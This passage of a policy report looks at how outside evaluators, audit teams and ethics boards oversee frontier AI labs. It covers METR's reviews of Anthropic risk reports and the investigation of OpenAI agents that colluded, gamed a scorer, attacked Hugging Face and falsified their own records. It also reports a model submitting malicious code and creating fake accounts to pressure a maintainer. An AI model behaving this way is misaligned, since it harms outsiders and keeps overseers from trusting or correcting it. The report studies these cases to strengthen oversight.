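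In November California sued both OpenAI's nonprofit and its company. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it broke its own internal policies. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

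No court has yet ruled on these claims. Still, a year after securing quarterly meetings with OpenAI's senior staff, the state was arguing in court that it could not get basic facts about the company's tests. It sued under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which can apply to businesses that never made a special agreement with the state.

### Choices in designing an ethics board

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an ethics board into five questions: what it is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and what resources it has. The answers depend on each other. For example, a board with veto power can do little without staff to find out what to veto.

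Unlike an internal board, an external board is legally separate from the company and works with it under a contract. The contract can make the board harder to ignore or abolish, but the company still negotiates the terms and may limit what the board sees. OpenAI's committee is somewhere between the two. It belongs to the parent nonprofit and has contractual rights over the company, but the nonprofit's and the company's boards share most of their members.

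Outside members have less reason to protect a product launch, but few of them know how to check whether a company's risk management works, and part-time members may not have enough time to do it. Google's council had a different problem, because employees whose work it was supposed to guide objected to one of its members.

A board's decisions can be advisory or binding. Advice may be enough when executives want it, and a company will probably share its doubts more freely with people who can't block a product. Axon's board shows the weakness of a purely advisory role. Meta's Oversight Board, by contrast, makes binding decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. A wrong decision can leave a harmful post online or remove a harmless one. A binding decision about a new AI model could cost the company far more, so executives have a stronger reason to limit what the board can decide.

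Besides reviewing releases, the board could advise directors on research priorities, commission an outside test, or offer employees a trusted place to report a safety flaw that their manager wants to ignore. Schuett and colleagues warn that adding a board can backfire if other teams start to rely on it and assess risks less thoroughly themselves. This is most dangerous when the board has time only for a quick check of their work.

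### An audit team that reports to the directors

OpenAI's former directors complained that they could not tell whether the information they received was accurate. Companies in other industries deal with this problem through internal audit, a permanent team that reports to the board and checks how well the company manages risk. Executives cannot interfere with its work.

*AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) distinguishes internal audit from ordinary risk management. A chief risk officer might tell the directors that the risk of a model helping hackers is low. The head of internal audit would tell them how far to trust that judgement, for example by pointing out that the test behind it was flawed. Executives who want to launch a product may play down its dangers, and part-time directors rarely have another source of information.

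Such a team could have compared a list of the models in live tests with the Deployment Safety Board's approvals, found no approval for the test in India, and told the directors. But Microsoft ran the test, so OpenAI's auditors would have needed access to Microsoft's records, and the companies' agreement would have had to grant it.

When Schuett wrote, most public companies had internal audit teams, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not appear to. In a survey of 51 experts, 86% agreed that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should have an internal audit team. Schuett admits that there is little empirical evidence for the benefits, and that they depend on whether the auditors are able and willing to find fault.

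Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) write in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that the audit team could examine a model's behaviour, the systems around it or how people make decisions about it. Auditing a model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it requires scarce experts and can delay a release, and the results go out of date as people find new ways to misuse the model. Auditing access controls and monitoring is cheaper and shows whether safeguards work in practice. Checking who can approve or override a release is cheapest, and the findings stay valid longest, but they reveal little about what the model can do.

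Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models came out about every 110 days, so a company that audited each part of its work once a year could release three models between audits. More frequent audits would help but take up more of the safety team's time. Gomez and colleagues suggest auditing different things at different intervals, since lines of authority change more slowly than models.

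The auditors could be employees or an outside firm, or the company could hire a head of audit who brings in specialists. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed team for its flexibility. The company can reserve its most sensitive material for employees, while outsiders add credibility. The company would still pay all the auditors, and the findings would go to its directors. The public would learn of a bad finding only if somebody chose to publish it or a law required its publication.

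### The case for insiders

Defenders of internal review argue that internal reviewers see more than outsiders can, and see it while there is still time to change a design. Schuett makes the first point about internal audit. An outside audit usually examines a company at one point in time, whereas an internal team is there all year and can learn about the company's habits and culture as well as its documents. Companies are also more willing to show secret research to their own staff. An external inspector who arrives just before a release may find a serious fault too late to fix it without retraining the model.

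OpenAI's record gives this argument some support. The committee's requests for data delayed several models. Researchers inside the company also found enough problems with GPT-6.1 Astra to keep it from the public, without any outsider having to prove that it would hurt anyone.

But early knowledge did not prevent the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had the evidence first, and its reviewers misjudged it. According to Not For Private Gain, an OpenAI team noticed in May 2026 that AI agents in supposedly separate tests were exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance. In late June, staff connected suspicious activity to one of the company's tests and advised that stopping it "was not required".

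The failure in 2022 was different, because nobody asked the Deployment Safety Board to review the test in India beforehand. An audit team might catch a missing approval fairly easily, but it would have a harder time showing that employees had misread an ambiguous warning. A company that wants to keep testing also has a reason to accept the reading that lets it continue.

Outsiders also cannot work out how often internal review succeeds, because they cannot count the times a reviewer objected and was overruled. OpenAI publicly explained the GPT-6.1 delay, but the committee's two requests emerged in sworn testimony, and a former employee revealed the Indian test.

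## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A risk report is a company's written argument, with evidence, about how much danger its models pose. Anthropic published a pilot report in October 2025 and let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, review it. By November 2026, METR had reviewed four more of the company's arguments. These reviews record objections that would normally stay inside a company, and some also record what Anthropic did about them.

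### The pilot

The pilot dealt with sabotage, which Anthropic defined as misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4, the company's most capable model when they started writing, was very low but not completely negligible. They considered nine ways the model could do harm, such as poisoning the training data of later models or copying its own weights out of the company's control. Their general argument was that Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and probably had no dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

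Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote an internal review, and METR wrote an external one. Both teams saw evidence that Anthropic left out of the published report. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received the unredacted report, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for dangerous autonomy. METR could also ask staff questions.

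Both teams agreed with the company's rating of the risk but doubted some of the arguments for it. Their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be, because Anthropic gave METR a draft of the internal review soon after METR began work. METR's main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue bad aims without spelling them out in its written reasoning, where testers would look for them, though METR thought this unlikely given the model's limited abilities.

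METR's most useful contribution came from asking Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for writing down bad intentions. A model penalised this way may keep the intentions but stop writing them down, which would falsely reassure anyone who reads its reasoning. Anthropic first answered, possibly in good faith, that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that it may not have been, and revised parts of its report.

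METR could check few of the other answers itself and relied on Anthropic's good faith for the rest. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's responses and compare their accounts, but it had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account broadly matched the company's. METR also said it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into Opus 4 compared with earlier models.

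Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions, which covered technical details such as how the company filters training data. METR found them reasonable. Anthropic also had the right to review METR's text before publication, but changed nothing. An earlier draft listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three and nine, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems in the meantime, so readers could not see all of METR's initial objections.

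### Four reviews in 2026

Anthropic then revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to provide for a risk report every three to six months. In it, the company promises only to "work towards" outside review, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, could request an outside review of the August 2026 report, but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR did its reviews because Anthropic agreed to them.

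| Review | Anthropic's claim | Non-public evidence | Redactions | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Five passages missing from the public report; a draft internal review; answers to more than two dozen questions | Five in Anthropic's report; METR also reworded one minor point in its review | Anthropic revised the report, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones |
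| May | The risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field is very low | Additional private material, and some from an earlier review | No specific redactions for METR to assess | Anthropic planned changes, and METR published a second review that anticipated them |
| October | The risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low | The internal version of the August report | None in METR's review | METR clarified some wording and part of its method |
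| November | The risk from automated research is low | The private August report, extensive internal data and about 15 staff interviews | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative | Anthropic promised to publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing |

METR published its March and May reviews in two versions. One assessed Anthropic's argument as METR first received it, and the other took account of revisions. METR recommended the first to readers. This fixed a weakness of the pilot, in which a company could keep an early mistake out of the published review by correcting it beforehand.

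### A survey of 16 employees

In its March review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company's rating but had two major objections. The first was that Opus 4.6 might recognise the artificial situations in Anthropic's tests and behave better in them than it otherwise would. The second was that the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour. While measuring how long a task the model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which the model cheated, compared with five for the previous model, although METR had not checked the two models in the same way.

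The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. It relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6, with better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three first said that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, which left no one who believed the model could do it. METR worried that the follow-up might have put pressure on them, though it did not know enough about the process to say how much.

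Anthropic's private answers settled some of METR's other concerns and raised new ones. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for incentives that might encourage a model to seek power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but staff had checked those and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. The company also admitted flaws in a test of whether the model could carry out a hidden task without attracting attention, and said the true score was probably lower than the published one. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more suspicious that other experiments had undetected flaws.

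The May review was about automated research, the possibility that AI models could take over scientific and technical work, including the development of AI. Anthropic again relied on a staff survey, this time counting a missing answer as a "no". METR also criticised the survey's small sample and the wording of its questions. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because evidence since the model's release, including METR's own tests, suggested that the model could not automate research in any key field.

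METR also said it would have been less confident in its March verdict if people had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. An evaluator would have no such evidence when reviewing a model before release or a model that a company keeps for internal use, so the quality of the company's argument matters much more for these models.

### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

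The August 2026 report was 186 pages long and covered February to July. In it, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The contents pages of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) list eight main claims in the company's argument. Three of them are that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company would probably be able to prevent catastrophic harm from several lesser kinds of misalignment.

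Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. METR's team read the internal version of the report but had no wider access for this review. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not redact anything, and METR said it had not changed any of its conclusions while the company reviewed its work.

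The best guess of METR's reviewers was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that a higher risk would have been detected. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

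The reason for a low risk rating affects how long it can last. A model might be rated low risk because it wouldn't try to cause harm, because it is being monitored, or because it isn't capable of causing the harm. The last reason stops applying once models gain that ability. METR agreed with Anthropic's low rating mostly for this last reason, and its agreement applied to the models Anthropic had in July.

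### The evidence missing from the November assessment

METR next assessed how quickly those abilities were growing. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, since faster research could produce dangerous models before safeguards are ready.

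They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If they are right, the limits that reassured METR in October may not last long.

An estimate of the acceleration rose from about 1.7 times to 1.9 when it included recent unreleased models, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR could also compare the private and public versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than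 too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was not false, but someone who read only that version could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

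Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher commenting on her colleagues' work, wrote that Anthropic now appeared to have passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

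Readers cannot judge for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining what was driving the speed-up would have shown other developers how to go faster and revealed commercial secrets.

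McCandlish's reason is plausible, and METR was free to disclose how much it had to leave out. But METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to weigh it. It would help if more people could examine that evidence. For now the public has to trust METR's interpretation, much as METR had to trust some of Anthropic's answers in the pilot.

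### From reviewing documents to working inside the company

When METR reviews a risk report, it responds to an argument that the company has framed. For its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, METR instead made its own assessment of whether AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm deliberately. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence it could publish, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

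In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking abilities. An outside partner had built the tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. The incidents led to a more specific inquiry.

Anthropic had found the first three incidents by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of test runs. In August, staff gathering transcripts for METR came across a set that the search had missed, and found a fourth incident in it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million, and Claude's review of those found no further cases as serious. METR's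 involvement was useful even without any analysis by METR, because preparing records for it exposed a gap in Anthropic's search.

In September Anthropic announced that METR would investigate the four incidents for eight weeks, or longer if METR considered it necessary. METR had already published criteria for such investigations. As of 5 November, METR's list of updates included no findings from the inquiry. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out that the assessment of research speed METR published that day was a separate project.

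On 15 October Anthropic said it had begun giving METR access close to an employee's. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, adds that the six are walled off from the rest of METR and that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them.

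Under the new terms, Anthropic can no longer veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, as it could in the March and October reviews. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public as long as it does not reveal what they cover. METR had said in March that it wanted to limit the company's control to redactions. The November assessment suggests that redactions alone can remove a great deal, though METR began that work before the new terms.

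Other evaluators have weaker rights than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest. Evaluators in that tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier would see more and could publish without approval, subject to redactions. Anthropic, the company under review, decides which tier each evaluator enters.

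### Doubts about METR's independence and capacity

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among an evaluator's requirements, meaning that the evaluator should not hold shares in the company or depend on it for money or operations. METR, which takes no payment for its evaluations, said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. With that much money from elsewhere, it could keep operating if any one company stopped working with it. But Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the November assessment. METR used them mostly to analyse data, so some of the analysis of Anthropic's evidence probably ran on Anthropic's models.

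Critics are more concerned about personal ties. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with people from AI laboratories. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the rules for accountants, who generally cannot audit people they have lived with or dated. *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile article in the conservative outlet The Blaze, repeats a New York Post report that METR grew out of an organisation led by Paul Christiano, a former housemate and colleague of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

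METR's record partly answers the concern about its personal ties to Anthropic. It has called one of Anthropic's arguments inadequate, described another as far from adequate, and suggested that the company's models had crossed a warning threshold. An evaluator protecting its friends would be unlikely to publish these criticisms just before the company's stock market debut. But METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating in all five reviews. Those ratings may be correct, since no catastrophe has happened, but nobody has yet seen how METR would handle a finding that should stop a release. Disclosing personal ties helps readers allow for them but doesn't remove them. Reviewers without such ties could repeat part of the work if Anthropic gave them the same access.

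Gyges also says that METR has too few people. Six embedded staff cannot read even a small part of what a company like Anthropic produces; the search alone covered 481 million transcripts. METR's new funding should let it hire more people, and AI can do some of the reading. A small team can also be effective if it chooses what to examine, as METR did when its question about training pressure led to a correction in the pilot. But a small team is much less likely to notice a problem that nobody at the company thinks to mention.

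Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges replied in September, before Anthropic published its terms, that METR has no authority over the company that the company cannot revoke. Anthropic gave up its veto over findings in those terms, which addresses part of the criticism. But the terms do not give METR a bank supervisor's power to call on a public authority that can order changes. If METR concluded that a model was too dangerous for internal use, it could publish a warning, but Anthropic could keep using the model.

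METR's own security is another concern, since an evaluator that holds a company's secrets is a target for attackers. In August it disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year, in which attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models and later systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they did not reach any sensitive information. Working on Anthropic's computers should reduce the risk, because fewer secrets need to leave the company. But a leak from METR would give other companies a strong argument for keeping evaluators out.

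### The UK institute's test

Outside testers can also put the public at risk. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did for such tests, and the safeguards Anthropic applies to its generally released models were off. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

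In one case the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". The maintainer, like the Reddit users in the Zurich experiment, had not agreed to take part in research.

The institute published an account on 4 August and no longer leaves internet access on by default. In October it published a further investigation at the same time as Anthropic's. This was a fuller public response than many companies give, but it came after the incident, which the institute's own decision had made possible. The test also came too late for Anthropic's August risk report. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the company had not yet reviewed the transcripts, so its "low" rating did not take them into account.

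The institute, which had no commercial interest in Anthropic, had therefore run a test with weaker containment than Anthropic's partner had intended for its own tests, where the internet connection was a mistake. A reviewer who checked only whether the institute had followed its usual procedure would have approved the test, because the procedure allowed the connection. Someone needed to ask beforehand what the model might do to people outside the exercise, and to be able to stop a run when the model reached them. Government testers and hired contractors need this kind of review as much as the companies that build the models.

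## The investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a closed environment, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages, and about 700 went on to attack the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who investigated the incident as outsiders with OpenAI's permission, report these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

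ExploitGym asks an agent to break into a program through one particular flaw. The ExploitGym paper estimates that this is unintentionally impossible for roughly 30–40% of the programs. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automated scorer, which led to the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model, and about 5% ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

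According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to discover that its own agents were the intruders, and by then Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI later said the agents had also compromised login details on four other platforms.

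### METR's criteria for investigating an incident

METR published its criteria for investigating such incidents on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. It wanted investigators to find out what the agents did, how their reasoning developed and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also wanted investigators to trace the behaviour to its causes in training, and to judge whether the developer's planned fixes would remove those causes.

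Investigators cannot answer all of this from logs alone, so METR asked that they be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. They would also need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and automated searches of the training data to see how often similar incidents had occurred during training. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggested removing part of the training data, retraining the model, and checking whether the behaviour changes. It accepted that all this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower investigation could give the public basic facts sooner.

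### Seven questions, six days

OpenAI agreed to a narrow investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They could ask:

- which models took part, and whether OpenAI used them only for testing
- what instructions the agents had received
- what the agents did, and in what order
- how the agents reasoned, and how this changed
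- whether they tried to conceal their actions
- whether they collaborated
- whether the design of ExploitGym contributed to the misbehaviour

Of the seven questions, OpenAI asked for the one about ExploitGym. The other six resembled questions in METR's proposal, but the scope excluded METR's questions about training, worse behaviour and any wider pattern of incidents. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs.

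OpenAI also chose the period that the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the evidence came from the last week of it. By OpenAI's own account, agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after 13 July, but the investigators could not examine either. OpenAI said it picked 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day. That is a reasonable end date for a study of Hugging Face, but a strange one for a study of OpenAI, because agents were still compromising its systems.

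OpenAI's outside investigators had no mandate to look for a wider pattern of incidents. That limit became more important in November, when California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general called the incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The original plan allowed two days at OpenAI's offices, the only place where the investigators could study the logs. OpenAI then invited them back twice, for two more days each time.

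| Visit | Agent transcripts available | State of the investigation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | The team could not draw confident conclusions, because it did not know how complete the records were |
| 5–6 August | The same set of about 285 | The team understood the main types of message, and found that most of the relevant activity was missing from the transcripts |
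| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in total | The team could trace how the agents organised themselves, and found that some had falsified parts of their own records |

Cotra told The New York Times, in an article carried by The Indian Express, that the team learned about the complex way the agents had organised themselves only on its last day in the building. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days and not allowed the extra visits, the public report would have had far fewer findings, and possibly some wrong ones.

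### Testing whether the records were complete

An outsider given a sample of a company's records usually cannot tell what is missing. OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and the investigators had no list of all the agents to check them against.

The investigators also had a copy of the agents' main message board. It had about 1.2 million entries, which Wijk and colleagues pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

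OpenAI had earlier turned down a request for broader data because assembling it would take too long. After the tracing exercise, it supplied about 1,200 transcripts, this time chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the board. The investigators tested the enlarged set with another 100 messages. They found the exact action behind 93 and evidence of the author for six more. They concluded that they had well over 95% of the relevant agents, and a little over 90% of the activity after allowing for gaps within transcripts.

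Outside evaluators could use the same method elsewhere by asking for two sets of records that should match and comparing them. One weakness here was that OpenAI supplied both sets. Another was that OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board much, but could not rule it out.

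### Reading the logs with a related model

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the fragments of words that a language model processes). The three investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, so they had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free, and took no other payment.

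GPT-5.6 Sol was a poor source of evidence about the attack because it had taken part in it. In a separate evaluation, METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The investigators did not notice the model lying to them, but they were not confident they would have caught a lie.

They did catch many ordinary mistakes. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. One of those agents had used stolen login details to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-sounding description. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because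 other agents on the message board had approved the submission. Wijk told The New York Times that the analysis was "very credulous".

The investigators checked samples by hand, but the messages were hard to follow out of context and the analysis came to more than a thousand pages. They ran 12 automated searches of the full set of transcripts, but did not have time to read and use much of the output from three of them, including one for attempts to evade security monitoring. An early search for deception missed the falsified records. A later search found them in at least 96 transcripts, though all the examples the team saw looked like small tests.

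The investigators can quote the agents' written reasoning to support their finding that agents joined the attack while knowing it was outside their task. Their finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people depends much more on GPT-5.6 Sol having noticed the attempts. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that their searches could have missed stronger examples.

Without AI, the investigators could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had, but they could have had another developer's model re-read a sample of the logs. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong asked whether OpenAI had allowed this. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, could have run on OpenAI's own computers, so the logs would not have had to leave the company. It might have made its own mistakes, but it would have had less in common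 with the agents under investigation.

### What the investigators could not test

The investigators could not use the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it prevented the experiments most likely to explain the incident. For example, investigators could have given the model only solvable tasks to see whether it still tried to cheat. Instead, they had to infer from the logs that impossible tasks had pushed agents towards the attack.

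| METR's criteria | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | Nearly complete for the message board from 7 to 13 July; almost nothing from earlier or later |
| Staff interviews | Conversations with nine researchers in some depth |
| Searches of the training data | None; the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
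| Retraining experiments | None |

The investigation was therefore most informative about what happened in one week. It could reveal little about why the model was inclined to behave this way, and it could not establish whether OpenAI's repairs would prevent a repeat, which is the question that matters most to the next company in Hugging Face's position.

### OpenAI's control over what evaluators publish

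OpenAI has usually had some control over what its outside evaluators publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from contracts that required evaluators to get the company's written approval before publishing research, and that treated the contract terms as confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed the research for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It also said that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and never bases payment on the results.

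METR worked under a similar restriction when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's text. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential material, and said the review had not changed its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

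For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI had no general right to approve the report, but it could remove any non-public information except a broad description of the scope and terms. It had agreed at the outset that the investigators could publish that description. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the research model had been trained and used that would have helped readers understand where the behaviour came from.

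Wijk and colleagues exchanged drafts with OpenAI from 1 August until 24 August. OpenAI's comments led to corrections and to changes in structure, emphasis and tone. Wijk and colleagues said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they had noted it. Concern about relations with companies had affected some of their decisions, as it had with METR's *Frontier Risk Report*. This time the concern was that a difficult experience might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate the next incident. They stood by their findings, but readers cannot tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.

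### Was it independent?

One commenter on LessWrong wrote that the work "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could edit it and could refuse to invite the same people back. The commenter praised the investigators and blamed these terms. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research and was closer to the investigation, told The New York Times that it had covered only a small part of the incident, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing it.

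Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee and now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, said trade secrets do not justify such limits. She pointed out that outside experts get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have intellectual property to protect.

OpenAI published a 38-page report on the same day as the investigators' 91-page one. The Indian Express describes OpenAI's report as covering the whole two months of the incident, but in less depth. The outside report gave much more detail about how the agents organised the attack and why. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early accounts had said that the aim was to steal answers to the test, but hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the main motive.

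The investigators also improved OpenAI's evidence. Their tracing exercise showed how much was missing from the first transcripts, and OpenAI supplied more in response. OpenAI said the collaboration set an important precedent and that it would use the lessons to support future investigations. Its own report drew partly on the investigators' work, but they did not see the report before publication and had no mandate to check its claims.

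The critics are right that OpenAI controlled too much of the investigation for it to be a reliable judgment of the company. It is still good evidence about the agents, because the findings embarrassed OpenAI and the investigators published enough about their methods and limits for readers to see where the evidence was weak. An investigation that OpenAI could not narrow or cancel would have been better, but none was available that August.

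### Three dismissals

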